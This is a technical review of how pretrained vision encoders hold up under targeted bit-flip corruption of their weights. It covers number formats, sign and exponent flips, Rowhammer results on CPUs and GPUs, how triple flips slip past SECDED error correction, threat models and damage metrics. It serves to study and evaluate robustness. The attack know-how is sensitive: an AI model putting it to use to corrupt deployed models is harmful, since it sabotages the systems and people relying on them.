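# Robustness of pretrained vision encoders to targeted weight corruption

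## Pretrained image encoders and how their weights are stored

A pretrained vision encoder is the part of an image network that turns pixels into features, which are lists of numbers that summarise what a picture contains. A developer trains it once on a large and varied collection of images, and other people then reuse it for their own tasks. What the encoder learns in training is stored in its weights, which are millions of numbers in a file or in a computer's memory. Targeted weight corruption means changing a few of those numbers, chosen for the damage the changes cause. A bit-flip attack does this by inverting single bits in memory. How much harm one flipped bit can do depends on where its weight is in the network and how the computer encodes that weight.

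### Encoders and heads

A second, much smaller part, the head, turns the encoder's features into the output that a task needs: a class label, a box around an object, or a mask that marks the object's pixels. The experiments in *CLIP meets Model Zoo Experts* (2023) kept image encoders fixed and gave them a different head for each task. They used a single linear layer for classification, which computes a weighted sum of the features for each class. For boxes and masks, they used the more elaborate heads of Mask R-CNN, a widely used detection system. Pretraining is the first, general round of training, and a downstream task is one for which someone later reuses the encoder.

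In *Carve VFM*, Mecharbat, Elsayed and colleagues (2026) reused one pretrained encoder for twelve tasks, leaving its weights unchanged and training a new linear head for each task. The encoder has 85.7 million weights and comes from DINOv3, a family of models that learn from images without labels. With the new heads, it classified 94.3% of test images correctly on Stanford Cars and 80.0% on the Describable Textures Dataset (DTD). Stanford Cars has 196 classes and tests fine-grained classification, in which all the classes belong to one category and look alike. DTD has 47 classes of texture, and the shape of the object hardly matters. *DINOv3* (2025) reports 95.0% and 87.2% on the same two datasets for a much larger model in the family, with 7 billion weights.

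In the *VISReg* (2026) recipe, an encoder of this size (a "ViT-B") passes 3,072 features to a linear head. The head has about 602,000 weights for the car classes and 144,000 for the textures, both under 1% of the encoder's count. Nearly all the bits that a fault could hit are therefore in the encoder, which the car and texture classifiers share.

Frozen reuse leaves the encoder unchanged, while fine-tuning continues training on the downstream task and adjusts the encoder's weights along with the head. Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) tried both in *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, using ResNet-50, an older encoder that they had pretrained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 classes. On Stanford Cars, the frozen encoder reached 44.5% and the fine-tuned one 91.0%. The gap was much smaller on DTD, at 68.1% against 75.1%. This is probably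 because pretraining on ImageNet does little to teach a network to distinguish one model year from the next. As *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (2018) points out, ImageNet has only 10 broad car classes, such as "sports car", while Stanford Cars separates cars by make, model and year. The DINOv3 result suggests that newer pretraining has made fine-tuning far less necessary on this benchmark.

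A frozen encoder in a finished product is bit-for-bit identical to the file its developer published. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so anyone measuring weight corruption has to check again whether the bits that mattered in the published file still matter.

### Two families of encoder

ResNet-50 is a convolutional network. Its basic unit is the kernel, a small grid of weights that the network slides across the image. At each position, the network multiplies the weights by the pixel values beneath them and adds up the products. A textbook kernel for detecting horizontal edges has the rows (1, 2, 1), (0, 0, 0) and (−1, −2, −1). Over an even grey area, the positive and negative products cancel and the sum is 0. Where bright pixels of value 1 lie above dark pixels of value 0, the sum is 4. Training often produces similar kernels in the first layers, and later layers combine their outputs to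 detect larger patterns.

The DINOv3 encoder is a vision transformer. It cuts the image into square patches, usually 16 pixels wide, and turns each patch into a vector, which in a ViT-B has 768 numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of blocks, each with an attention part, which lets patches exchange information, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each patch separately. In the attention part, three weight matrices compute a query, a key and a value for every patch. How closely one patch's query matches another's key determines how much the second patch's value contributes to a weighted sum for the first, and a fourth matrix transforms that sum. The MLP widens each vector from 768 numbers to 3,072, applies a simple non-linear function, and narrows it back to 768.

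Multiplying out the matrix sizes gives about 2.4 million attention weights and 4.7 million MLP weights per block. Twelve blocks make roughly 85 million, which is almost the whole encoder. (Transformer papers also use "head" for the parallel channels inside attention. Here, a head on its own always means the task-specific part.)

Both designs use every weight many times per image. A convolutional network applies each kernel weight at every position of the kernel, and a transformer applies each weight to every patch. One wrong weight therefore causes errors across the whole image, and later layers take those errors as input.

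### What one bit does to a weight

Deep learning software commonly keeps a weight as a 32-bit floating-point number. The 85.7 million weights above then fill about 343 megabytes, or 2.7 billion bits. One bit, s, holds the sign. Eight bits hold the exponent e, and the remaining 23 hold the mantissa m, which supplies the finer digits. Galil, Kimhi and El-Yaniv (2025), in *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization*, give the usual formula for the value:

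w = (−1)^s × 2^(e − 127) × (1 + m/2^23)

A weight of 0.5 has the fields s = 0, e = 126 and m = 0, because 2^(126 − 127) is 0.5. Inverting the sign bit, called a sign flip, turns any weight w into −w, so 0.5 becomes −0.5. Inverting the top exponent bit, which counts for 128, raises e from 126 to 254, and the weight becomes 2^127, or about 1.7 × 10^38. Inverting the lowest mantissa bit changes 0.5 by about 0.00000006, which is too small for an accuracy test to detect.

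Flipping the top exponent bit shrinks a weight of magnitude 2 or more to almost nothing, because that bit is already set. Most trained weights are well below 2, so the flip usually makes them much larger. This is consistent with a survey of 19 convolutional networks summarised in *Achilles Bits in Deep Neural Networks* (Hong, 2020). Hong and his colleagues looked for single bits whose inversion makes a network lose more than 10% of its accuracy. Most of the bits they found were in the exponent, and most caused the damage when flipped from 0 to 1.

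Many deployed models use a coarser format to save memory and time. Quantisation divides each weight by a chosen step size and rounds the result to a whole number. With 8 bits per weight, the encoder above shrinks to about 86 megabytes. The whole numbers are usually stored in two's complement, in which the top bit counts for −128 and the other seven for 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. The number 90 is 64 + 16 + 8 + 2, with the top bit at 0. Changing the top bit to 1 adds −128 and gives −38.

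The top bit of an 8-bit weight also decides its sign, but flipping it turns 90 into −38, not −90, because the flip moves every weight by exactly 128 steps, whatever its size. A floating-point sign flip changes a weight by twice its own size, so it is dangerous for large weights and nearly harmless for tiny ones. With a step of 0.005, the two flips compare as follows.

| Weight before the flip | In steps | Change from a floating-point sign flip | Change from an 8-bit top-bit flip |
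|---|---|---|---|
| 0.015 | 3 | 0.03 | 0.64 |
| 0.32 | 64 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 0.45 | 90 | 0.90 | 0.64 |
| 0.635 | 127 | 1.27 | 0.64 |

The 8-bit flip changes a weight more than the sign flip does when the weight's magnitude is below 64 steps, and less when it is above. The quantised format also limits the damage to any one weight, since no value in it can reach 10^38. The step size often differs from layer to layer, so a change of 128 steps can be big in one layer and modest in another.

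Targeting the largest weights therefore has a clear rationale in floating point but a weaker one in 8-bit integers. For the same reason, claims about "sign flips in a quantised model" need checking. Galil and colleagues, for instance, compare several attacks on models they label INT8 but don't describe how those models encode integers, so a reader cannot tell from the label alone whether a sign flip changes w to −w or shifts it by 128 steps.

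### Altered images are a different problem

An older meaning of "robust" in this field is resistance to adversarial examples, which are images that someone has altered, usually too slightly for a person to see, so that a network misreads them. Salman and colleagues show a picture of a pig that a well-known classifier labels "airliner" after such a change. Their robust encoders come from adversarial training, which looks for the worst alteration of each training image up to a size limit ε and teaches the network to withstand it. This search changes the pixels and leaves the weights fixed, so only a test on the weights can show whether an encoder trained with a high ε also tolerates weight faults.

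A corrupted weight also has a more lasting effect than an altered image. It stays in memory and affects every image the network processes, including unaltered ones, until someone reloads a clean copy, whereas an attacker who alters images has to alter each one. Galil and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car, where an attacker working through pixels must keep manipulating what the camera sees, but one who can write to the stored weights, for instance through malicious software or disturbed memory cells, needs to do so only once.

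### Random faults, chosen faults and the pruning puzzle

Random corruption alters bits regardless of their effect, as a failing memory chip might, while targeted corruption selects bits for their effect. Galil and colleagues flipped random sign bits in 48 ImageNet models and found that many kept their accuracy even after 100,000 flips, but sixteen networks in their defence experiments lost at least half their accuracy under the same treatment.

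The result also applies only to sign bits. If random flips can land on any of the 32 bits, about one in 32 hits a top exponent bit, so 100,000 flips would include some 3,000 of those. Hong reports that a single blind flip in VGG16, a large older network, has a 1.32% chance of reducing accuracy by more than 10%. If flips act independently, 52 of them give an even chance of at least one such drop. In a simulation of memory faults that the attacker could not aim, an average of 62% of attempts did that much damage, ranging from 4% to 96% depending on the memory chip. Random faults can therefore be called harmless for sign bits in many networks, but not for 32-bit weights as a whole.

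It is surprising that a network can fail over one or two weights, given what engineers know from pruning, the practice of deleting weights to make a network smaller. Hong notes that pruning can remove up to 90% of a network's weights with no loss of accuracy, yet changing one well-chosen bit can eliminate up to 99% of its accuracy. Mecharbat and colleagues pruned a current encoder, the DINOv3 model, from 85.7 million weights to 60 million, and its mean accuracy over the twelve tasks went from 90.6% to 90.8%. At 20 million weights, however, the mean was 54.3%, and accuracy on Stanford Cars fell to 12.7%.

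Hong argues that the two findings describe different cases. Pruning methods are designed to remove the weights that matter least, so their results measure the best case. Tests with random errors measure the average case, while an attacker looks for the worst. An average over thousands of harmless weights can easily hide a few that cause severe damage when corrupted. Results from pruning methods that choose weights badly support this explanation. At the same budget of 60 million weights, SNIP-Magnitude, one of the older methods that Mecharbat and colleagues tested, left a mean accuracy of only 50.2%.

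Pruned networks are also repaired, unlike corrupted ones. Mecharbat and colleagues adjust the surviving weights to compensate for those they removed, and they measured the effect of this repair on a smaller DINOv3 encoder. When they cut that encoder from 21.6 million to 14 million weights, taking an even share from each layer, mean accuracy on three datasets was 31.7% without repair and 78.2% with it. Much of the tolerance for pruning, at least at this level of compression, therefore depends on repair and is not evidence that an encoder can withstand damage on its own.

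The harm from corrupting a weight depends far more on what the weight does in the network than on the size of the change. A sign flip changes a weight by twice as much as deleting it does, so even if harm grows with the square of the change, the flip is only four times as bad. In the edge kernel above, flipping the sign of the 2 in the top row makes that row (1, −2, 1). The response to the bright-over-dark edge falls from 4 to 0, and the response to an even area of brightness 1 changes from 0 to −4. The kernel no longer detects these edges and instead responds to blank surfaces, at every position in every image. Galil and colleagues illustrate the same failure with a real first-layer kernel from a trained network.

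Their best-known result is on ResNet-50, where flipping the signs of two weights removed 99.8% of the model's ImageNet accuracy. They chose those weights by combining each weight's size with information from one forward and backward pass on a random input. When they instead chose two weights from the first layers by size alone, the flips removed 6.6%.

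## Deciding which faults and attackers to test against

Galil and colleagues ruined ResNet-50 with two sign flips, but they assumed an attacker who can read every weight, run the network once and invert exactly the chosen bits. An attacker who lacks one of these abilities may need many more flips or may fail altogether. A claim that an encoder "fails after k flips" (k is the flip budget, the number of bits the attacker may change) therefore means little without a threat model, which describes who or what is changing the bits.

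### The choices behind a test

Radiation and electrical interference can flip bits without an attacker. To test for these random faults, evaluators flip randomly chosen bits over many trials and report the average loss of accuracy. When testing against an adversary, they report only the worst loss they can find.

Attackers differ in which bits they can change. Galil and colleagues point out that compromised firmware and malicious software with system privileges can both change chosen bits. Electrical disturbance changes only bits whose memory cells happen to be weak. Galil and colleagues also accept that their attack may work less well when an operator splits a model up and the attacker reaches only some of the weights.

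An attacker may know a lot about a model but be unable to run it. In *DeepHammer*, Yao, Rakin and Fan (2020) assume the attacker has the architecture, the exact weights and one batch of test images, which is enough to compute gradients, which measure how the model's error responds to each weight. They defend this assumption on the grounds that many services deploy public pretrained models and that attackers can sometimes recover private weights from leaks such as a chip's power use. The simpler of Galil and colleagues' two attacks needs no images and never runs the model.

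Number format can matter more than the number of flips. When Yao and colleagues flipped 100 random bits in an 8-bit ResNet-20, a very small network, accuracy fell by less than 1%. Ahmadilivani, Roots and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Limits of ECCs in Vision Transformers*, injected random errors into two small vision transformers with 32-bit floating-point weights. Average accuracy fell even at an error rate of one bit in 100 million, or about two flips per model. Two random flips have only a 6% chance of hitting a top exponent bit. The average therefore probably combines many undamaged runs with a few ruined ones, so testers should report the spread as well as the mean.

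Formats of the same width also differ in how much damage bit flips cause. In *On the Resilience of Text-to-Video Diffusion Models to Hardware Faults*, Coalson, Aahad and colleagues (2026) flipped two random bits in one random weight of a video generator. The generator's overall score dropped by 3.1% in bfloat16, 1.8% in 32-bit floating point and 1.2% in float16. They attribute the larger drop in bfloat16 to the fact that half of its 16 bits are exponent bits, so random flips land there more often. A video score does not translate into classification accuracy, but an encoder stored in bfloat16 is exposed to the same exponent flips.

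The last choice is whether to test bit flips in working memory or in the stored file. Reloading the weights clears flips in memory, but flips in the file return with every load and spread to every machine that copies it. The file is easier to check, because an operator can compute its cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of its contents that changes if even one bit does, and compare it with the developer's. A check at loading time cannot catch bits that flip in memory afterwards.

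### Four cases to compare

These choices could produce dozens of combinations. Four cover most of the published tests and the usual ways of reusing an encoder.

| Case | Knowledge | Use of the model | Choice of bits | Result to report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random memory errors | None, as there is no attacker | None | By chance, over all stored bits | Mean and spread over many draws |
| Attacker with data and gradients | Architecture, weights and some images | Many runs | Gradient search | Loss at each k, with the number of images used |
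| Attacker who can only read and write weights | Weights and the order of the layers | None, or one run on random input | Size and position of each weight | Loss at each k, beside the same number of random flips |
| Attacker who knows only the public encoder | The published file, but not the deployed weights, head or data | Runs on their own copy only | Any method, applied to that copy | Loss in the deployed model after flips at the same positions |

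The attacker who knows only the public encoder is not always the weakest of the three. If the product keeps that encoder frozen and in its original number format, the attacker has an exact copy of everything except the head, and can use gradients and public images to search it for damaging bit flips for as long as they like. Fine-tuning removes this advantage, and so does quantisation with settings the attacker cannot guess. The attack then depends on coordinate transfer, meaning that flips at positions chosen on one model also damage another. Yao and colleagues left attacks without the exact weights to future work, but suggested that an attacker might train a substitute model and reuse the flips found on it.

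### What researchers have done to real memory

Most weight-corruption studies change the weights in software and assume an attacker could do the same in hardware. The evidence that this is physically possible comes mainly from Rowhammer, in which very frequent access to one row of memory cells drains charge from neighbouring rows until some of their bits flip.

Yao and colleagues used a desktop computer with an Intel i7-3770 processor and DDR3 memory. They do not report whether the memory used error-correcting code (ECC), extra stored bits that allow flips to be detected or repaired, but Intel's desktop processors of that generation generally don't support it. About 600,000 bits in the memory module could flip, and the search considered only weight bits that could be matched to one of those locations. Across twelve combinations of network and dataset, 2 to 24 flips reduced accuracy to roughly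 chance. For VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, they flipped three different sets of 13 to 20 bits in memory. Each set took less than 100 seconds and left accuracy just under 11%, compared with 10% for guessing.

Weak cells were plentiful in that module, so Yao and colleagues repeated the test as if only one in a thousand of them existed. Two of the four networks still collapsed, but the attack missed its target on VGG-16 and ResNet-20. They attribute the ResNet-20 result to that network's small size. Operating systems allocate memory in pages, typically of 4,096 bytes, and the attack used at most one bit per page. At 8 bits per weight, ResNet-20 fills only about 66 pages, whereas the 85.7-million-weight DINOv3 encoder would fill some 21,000. Other things being equal, a shortage of weak cells should hamper an attacker much less on an encoder of that size.

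*GPUHammer* (2025) moved the experiment to graphics processors (GPUs), which do most neural network computation. Lin, Qu and Saileshwar switched off error correction (ECC) on an NVIDIA RTX A6000, a workstation GPU with GDDR6 memory, and found eight bits that would flip in the four sections of memory they tested. They found none on an A100 or an RTX 3080. They could not choose which weight to corrupt, so they moved the model by a random distance on each of 50 attempts, which placed a different weight in the weak cell, and kept the worst result. With two of the weak cells, the flip hit the top exponent bit of a 16-bit weight and destroyed the accuracy of all five ImageNet models they tried. With two others, it hit the mantissa and had almost no effect.

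| Memory and year | ECC | Model and weight format | Bits flipped | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDR3, desktop computer, 2020 | Not reported | MobileNet-V2, 8-bit integer | 2 | 72.01% | 0.19% |
| DDR3, desktop computer, 2020 | Not reported | ResNet-50, 8-bit integer | 23 | 75.56% | 0.17% |
| GDDR6, RTX A6000, 2025 | Off | ResNet-50, float16, top exponent bit | 1 | 80.26% | 0.02% |
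| GDDR6, RTX A6000, 2025 | Off | ResNet-50, float16, mantissa bit | 1 | 80.26% | 80.24% |

Galil and colleagues list the 23-flip result as a relative reduction of 75.4%, but that figure appears to be the loss in percentage points. The loss relative to the original accuracy is 99.8%.

The GPU result supports a budget of one exponent flip in 16-bit weights but offers little support for sign flips. Only one of the eight bits was the top bit of its byte, where a sign bit could sit, and it flipped from 1 to 0, so at most it could make a negative weight positive. Lin and colleagues could not damage models with 32-bit weights because none of the flips they had found would land on the top exponent bit, but they expected a longer search to find one that would.

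*GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) reports about 114,000 flips per gigabyte on an A6000 with ECC off, compared with 16 in the 2025 experiment, and about 378,000 on an A5000. Lin and colleagues saw none on the GPUs they tried with HBM, the stacked memory common in data centres, or on newer GDDR6 models. Even the high count on the A6000 does not give an attacker a high flip budget, because it amounts to roughly one bit in 75,000. A particular sign bit will therefore seldom lie on a weak cell unless the attacker can also steer where the model sits in memory. Lin and colleagues used these flips to cause outages and take over the computer, but did not demonstrate a fall in a model's accuracy. For an encoder on a GPU, physical experiments therefore directly support a test with k = 1 on exponent bits, while larger budgets are an extrapolation.

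### What error correction can and cannot fix

ECC memory stores check bits beside each group of data bits, and together they form a word. In a toy code with seven bits, three of them check bits, the memory recomputes the checks on every read. The result gives the position of a single flipped bit in binary: 011 for position 3, 101 for position 5, and 000 if nothing is wrong. If bits 3 and 5 both flip, their results combine digit by digit, with equal digits giving 0 and unequal digits giving 1. This gives 110, which is position 6. The memory then flips bit 6, which was correct, so the word now has three errors instead of two.

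SECDED (single-error correction, double-error detection), the common scheme for GPUs and servers, adds a parity bit, which records whether the number of 1s is odd or even. One flip changes the parity, but two flips leave it unchanged. If the checks find an error and the parity has not changed, the memory detects that two bits are wrong but cannot locate them. Three flips change the parity, just as one flip does. Flips at positions 3, 5 and 7 of the toy code give a check result of 001, so the memory inverts bit 1 and reports a successful repair.

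Lin and colleagues found this behaviour in the A6000. Its memory appears to protect each 16 bytes of data, enough for eight 16-bit weights, with one byte of SECDED code. Their GPUThor tests with ECC on caused 94 errors that the GPU detected but could not repair, and one triple flip that was treated as a corrected error. After an unrepairable error is detected, programs on the GPU keep using the damaged data for about 10 milliseconds, and then everything running there stops until a reset. An attacker trying to cause wrong labels would therefore nearly always cause an outage instead.

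For targeted corruption, the position of the flips matters more than their number. If ten chosen sign bits lie in ten different words, SECDED corrects all ten. To get one of them past the code undetected, the attacker needs at least two more flips in the same word at the same time. With ECC off, the A6000 produced about 57,000 flips, with only 53 double flips within 16 bytes and no triple flips.

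Coalson and colleagues chose two flips in one weight as the smallest fault that SECDED cannot correct, and let the model keep running with the corrupted value. That choice needs care because the A6000 results show that the hardware still detects two flips in a word, even though it cannot correct them. A silent two-bit fault suits memory that corrects single-bit errors but cannot detect larger ones. Under SECDED, the smallest silent fault has three flips in a word.

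SECDED works well against random errors. In simulations by Ahmadilivani and colleagues, transformers with SECDED kept high accuracy up to an error rate of one bit in 100,000, or about 1,800 flips in a 32-bit model. Codes over 64-bit words protected better than codes over 128-bit words, because SECDED can correct only one flipped bit per word and shorter words hold fewer weights. However, the 64-bit codes needed 12.5% extra storage instead of 7%.

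Many GPUs run without this protection. Lin and colleagues (2025) found that turning on ECC slowed machine-learning programs on the A6000 by 3% to 10%, and it also takes up about 6.5% of the memory. In *GPUBreach*, Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) found two cloud providers renting out A6000 and A4000 GPUs with ECC off by default. A tester has to check whether ECC is on in the machine that will run the encoder.

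### Why not replace the whole model?

One objection is that an attacker who can overwrite a few weights could overwrite all of them, or the software that uses them, and would have no reason to limit the number of bits flipped. The GPUBreach experiments support this objection. Lin and colleagues used Rowhammer to gain write access to all of a GPU's memory. Instead of changing the weights, they then changed a single branch instruction in NVIDIA's matrix-arithmetic library, and accuracy fell to 0% in models that had reached up to 80%.

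Galil and colleagues reply that hardware faults are too limited to make rewriting a model feasible, since Rowhammer typically gives an attacker only a few scattered flips. The eight weak bits of 2025 are consistent with this, but the later GPU work weakens the argument, because a single flip in the tables that control memory access can lead to full control. In the GPUThor tests with ECC off, this took about a minute. The reply still holds for attackers who cannot gain full control this way, for instance because the flips they can cause never fall in a useful part of those tables.

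They also reply that a handful of changed bits is harder to trace than a replaced model, even if the owner sees accuracy drop and suspects an attack. This is convincing only for bits flipped in memory after loading, where the file on disk stays unchanged and a restart removes the evidence. In a stored model, a file hash detects one flipped bit as reliably as a replaced file. A classifier that is right 0.02% of the time will also soon be noticed.

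The meaning of k therefore depends on the attacker. If the attacker can only cause hardware faults, k is a real limit, and a tester should justify its value with measurements on the same type of memory with the same ECC setting. An attacker with full software access has no such limit, so a result at k = 2 against such an attacker measures how fragile the encoder is but does not predict what the attacker would do.

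## Choosing a measure of damage

Most published tests measure weight corruption by the accuracy a model loses, either after a fixed number of bit flips or averaged over several flip counts. These two scores can rank the same encoders in opposite orders, and both have an upper limit that depends on the number of classes. They also almost completely miss corruption that leaves the model accurate on ordinary images but makes it fail on images with a pattern the attacker designed.

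### Accuracy reduction and its mean

Galil and colleagues define accuracy reduction, AR(k), as the share of a model's clean accuracy lost after k flips. mAR(N) is the mean of AR(k) over every k from 1 to N.

AR(k) = (clean accuracy − accuracy after k flips) / clean accuracy

mAR(N) = (AR(1) + AR(2) + … + AR(N)) / N

Most of the tests use N = 10. The table gives AR, in per cent, for some of the ImageNet tests. Deep Neural Lesion (DNL) selects weights in the early layers by size alone and flips their signs. 1P-DNL adds one pass on a random input. All three encoders are convolutional.

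| Flips (k) | ResNet-50, DNL | ConvNeXt-Base, DNL | EfficientNet-B4, DNL | EfficientNet-B4, 1P-DNL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.7 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 6.6 | 5.3 | 0.5 | 30.3 |
| 3 | 23.0 | 6.3 | 0.8 | 90.4 |
| 4 | 27.0 | 12.7 | 1.6 | 40.2 |
| 5 | 40.4 | 12.5 | 2.0 | 75.7 |
| 6 | 40.3 | 19.9 | 4.6 | 99.8 |
| 7 | 40.2 | 20.0 | 8.3 | 99.9 |
| 8 | 40.8 | 25.0 | 8.6 | 9.2 |
| 9 | 41.1 | 23.7 | 9.4 | 10.1 |
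| 10 | 51.9 | 28.4 | 97.8 | 99.9 |
| mAR(10) | 31.8 | 15.5 | 13.4 | 55.7 |

ResNet-50 starts at 80.39% accuracy. An AR of 6.7% after one flip means the model keeps 93.3% of that accuracy, which brings it to 75.0%. After ten flips it keeps 48.1%, which brings it to 38.7%. The mean of the ten AR values is 31.8%. The loss after ten flips is 51.9% of the clean accuracy but only 41.7 percentage points, so a report has to specify which measure it uses.

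The ResNet-50 column also conflicts with other figures in the same paper. In a comparison of sign and exponent flips, Galil and colleagues give this model an AR(10) of 99.7% and an mAR(10) of 52.7% under sign flips. In a comparison with other attacks, they list 6.6% after one flip, 40.4% after five and 99.7% after eight. The column agrees with these figures up to the fifth flip and differs somewhere after it. DNL always picks the same weights in a given model, so the conflict is not due to chance. It may come from a different copy of the model or a different selection rule. Anyone who needs the ten-flip figure would have to rerun the test.

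EfficientNet-B4 under DNL shows how far AR and mAR can differ. Its AR(10) is 97.8%, which leaves an accuracy of 1.8%, but its mAR(10) is only 13.4% because the first nine flips do little damage. It therefore looks slightly more robust by mAR than ConvNeXt-Base, which has an mAR(10) of 15.5% but still classifies 60.0% of images correctly after ten flips. If a model loses nearly all its accuracy at flip j and doesn't recover, its mAR(N) is at least roughly (N − j + 1)/N, so a collapse at the last of ten flips adds only about 10 points. A test of EfficientNet-B4 that stopped at nine flips would have missed the collapse and given an mAR(9) of 4.0%.

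mAR is useful as a summary of how early the damage comes. It cannot replace the curve, and a tester who has a particular budget in mind should quote AR at that budget.

### More flips can do less damage

Under 1P-DNL, EfficientNet-B4 loses 99.9% of its original accuracy at seven flips but 9.2% at eight. Its absolute accuracy rises from about 0.1% to 75.1%, then collapses again at ten flips.

If every budget uses the same ranking of the weights, the set of eight contains the same seven weights plus one more, so the eighth flip must have undone most of the damage. That can happen when one flip inverts a signal and another inverts it back. But 1P-DNL ranks weights using a random input, so a fresh input for each budget could also have produced a set of eight that doesn't contain the same seven. Saving the list of flipped weights at every k would show which happened.

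The drop also affects which figure a tester should report. An attacker who can run the model would notice the collapse at seven flips and stop there, even if allowed eight, so the relevant figure is the largest AR at any budget up to k, which is 99.9% for k = 8. An attacker who can only read and write weights cannot tell when to stop, so the right figure is 9.2%.

### The ceiling set by guessing

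A wrecked classifier usually still gets a few images right by luck. Suppose its answers no longer have any connection with the images, and it picks class c with probability q_c. If the test set has C classes of equal size, each pick is right with probability 1/C. The q_c add up to 1, so the expected accuracy is 1/C whether the model guesses evenly or gives the same answer every time. Putting 1/C into the definition of AR gives the loss of a model reduced to guessing:

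AR at guessing = 1 − (1/C) / clean accuracy

| Classes | Example | Clean accuracy 60% | Clean accuracy 80% | Clean accuracy 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | ImageNet | 99.83% | 99.88% | 99.89% |
| 196 | Stanford Cars | 99.15% | 99.36% | 99.46% |
| 100 | FGVC-Aircraft (aircraft variants) | 98.33% | 98.75% | 98.95% |
| 47 | DTD | 96.45% | 97.34% | 97.76% |
| 2 | A two-way text task | 16.67% | 37.50% | 47.37% |

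An AR of 97.3% on the textures of DTD can therefore mean that a model does no better than guessing, while on ImageNet a model with 80% clean accuracy and the same AR still scores about 2.2%, over twenty times the rate for guessing. Small differences between datasets near the top of the scale don't show which encoder suffered more. To compare tasks with very different numbers of classes (C), a tester can divide the lost accuracy by (clean accuracy − 1/C) instead of by the clean accuracy, so that guessing scores 100% on every balanced task.

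The ceiling is also an easy check on published numbers. A score well above it means that the model did worse than guessing, which needs an explanation. A tiny excess matters less. Lin and colleagues report 0.02% accuracy for ResNet-50 after one exponent flip, below the 0.1% expected from guessing among 1,000 classes, but the gap is only 0.08 percentage points and the model is useless either way.

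### Scores below guessing on text tasks

One set of results fails this check by a wide margin. Galil and colleagues also attacked BERT, a text encoder, after fine-tuning it to label sentences from film reviews as positive or negative (the SST-2 task). They report a clean accuracy of 93.16% and an mAR(10) of 82.43%. Taken literally, these figures mean that the average accuracy under attack was 93.16 × 0.1757, or about 16.4%. SST-2's two classes are nearly equal in size, so guessing should score about 50%, which should limit AR to about 46.3%.

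The same problem affects all nine mAR values reported for three text encoders on three two-way tasks. The values range from 69.99% to 83.07%, which implies an average accuracy between 15% and 27%. The classes in one task, MRPC, are unequal in size, so a model that always gave the rarer answer would score around a third, which is still higher than the accuracy implied by the MRPC figures.

A classifier can do worse than guessing if the corruption swaps its answers. A two-class model that is right 16% of the time still separates the classes well, because reversing every answer would make it right 84% of the time. Sign flips could cause this, but it seems unlikely that they did so on average across nine models. The scoring may instead have counted invalid outputs as errors, so that a broken model's accuracy could fall towards 0%. The simplest explanation may be that the text results use the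 guessing-adjusted scale described above. On that scale, 82.43% would put BERT's average accuracy at 57.6%, which is plausible.

Galil and colleagues say the average for the text tasks covers "the first ten attack configurations", but not whether a configuration is a flip budget. Knowing this would not explain the reported mAR of 82.43%, because no average of accuracies at or above 50% can produce it. Someone with the corrupted models could settle the question by counting how often each true class received each answer. Until then, the text figures are weak support for any claim about how severely sign flips damage an encoder. The ImageNet scores of 99.8% do not have this problem, because the ceiling for ImageNet is almost 99.9%.

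### Flips needed and error rates tolerated

A tester can also count the flips needed to cause a chosen loss of accuracy, rather than measure the loss after a fixed number of flips k. ResNet-50 under DNL first loses 10% of its accuracy at three flips and 50% at ten. ConvNeXt-Base loses 10% at four flips but does not reach 50% within the budget. EfficientNet-B4 passes 10%, 50% and 90% at the tenth flip. This measure shows the sudden collapse that mAR hides, and it is easy to compare with the number of flips a given memory module allows.

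The threshold has to be the same for every model and attack. If one attack is reported as "5 flips, 99.3%" and another as "10 flips, 90.9%", the reader can't tell when the second attack passed 90% or whether it would ever reach 99%. If a model does not reach the threshold within 10 flips, the result is "more than 10", and averaging it as 10 would make the model look weaker than it is.

For random faults, researchers often vary the bit error rate, the share of stored bits that are wrong. Baradaran, Baradaran and colleagues (2025), in *Zero Memory Overhead Approach for Protecting Vision Transformer Parameters against Bit-flip Faults*, use BERZAD ("bit error rate with zero accuracy drop"). This is the highest error rate at which a model loses no accuracy, judged with a 95% confidence interval. They computed it separately for different bit positions in several vision transformers and found that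 flips in the lowest bits had very little effect.

BERZAD depends heavily on how the tester runs the experiment. If "no loss" means that the confidence interval still includes the clean accuracy, a test with few runs has a wide interval and makes the model look more robust than a test with more runs would. Baradaran and colleagues address this in their overall accuracy tests by repeating the injections until they reach a set confidence level. They also exclude the top exponent bit to avoid infinite or undefined values, so their error rates apply to a milder fault than random flips over all 32 bits.

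Model size complicates comparisons at a fixed error rate. One study found that larger transformers were more vulnerable and suggested that errors spread through the network. But at an error rate of one in 10 million bits, a 32-bit encoder with 22 million weights has about 70 flipped bits, and one with 86 million has about 275. Part of the difference in vulnerability may come from the larger number of flips. Plotting accuracy against both the error rate and the number of flips would show how much.

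The error rate that a network can tolerate from random faults is not a safe limit for targeted faults. ResNet-50 has about 25.6 million weights, or 820 million bits in 32-bit format, so the two sign flips that ruined it amount to an error rate of about 2.4 in a billion.

### Random controls and repeated runs

The random-flip control tests whether the choice of weights mattered, which a large AR alone does not show. It repeats the test on randomly chosen weights and keeps everything else the same, including the number of flips, the bit position and the layers. If the attack flips sign bits in early layers, random flips across the whole model are too easy a comparison, because they change the layer as well as the weight.

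Results for a large language model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, show why an attack and its random control must flip the same bit position. Galil and colleagues restricted both to the model's first five blocks. Two chosen sign flips reduced its accuracy on a set of mathematics problems from 78% to 0%, while after 27 random sign flips it still scored 70%, so for sign bits the choice of weight accounts for nearly all the damage. With exponent bits, one chosen flip also reduced accuracy to 0%, but one random flip reduced it to 6%. Nearly any exponent flip in those blocks is apparently about as damaging, so searching for the best one adds little. Comparing the chosen exponent flip with random sign flips would have greatly exaggerated the importance of the search.

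The same test had only 50 questions, so the drop from 78% to 70% is a difference of four answers. Image tests are larger but vary in size. EfficientNet-B4's AR of 0.4% after one DNL flip corresponds to about 165 of the 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set. On DTD's test split of 1,880 images, the same loss would be about six images, too few to support a ranking of encoders.

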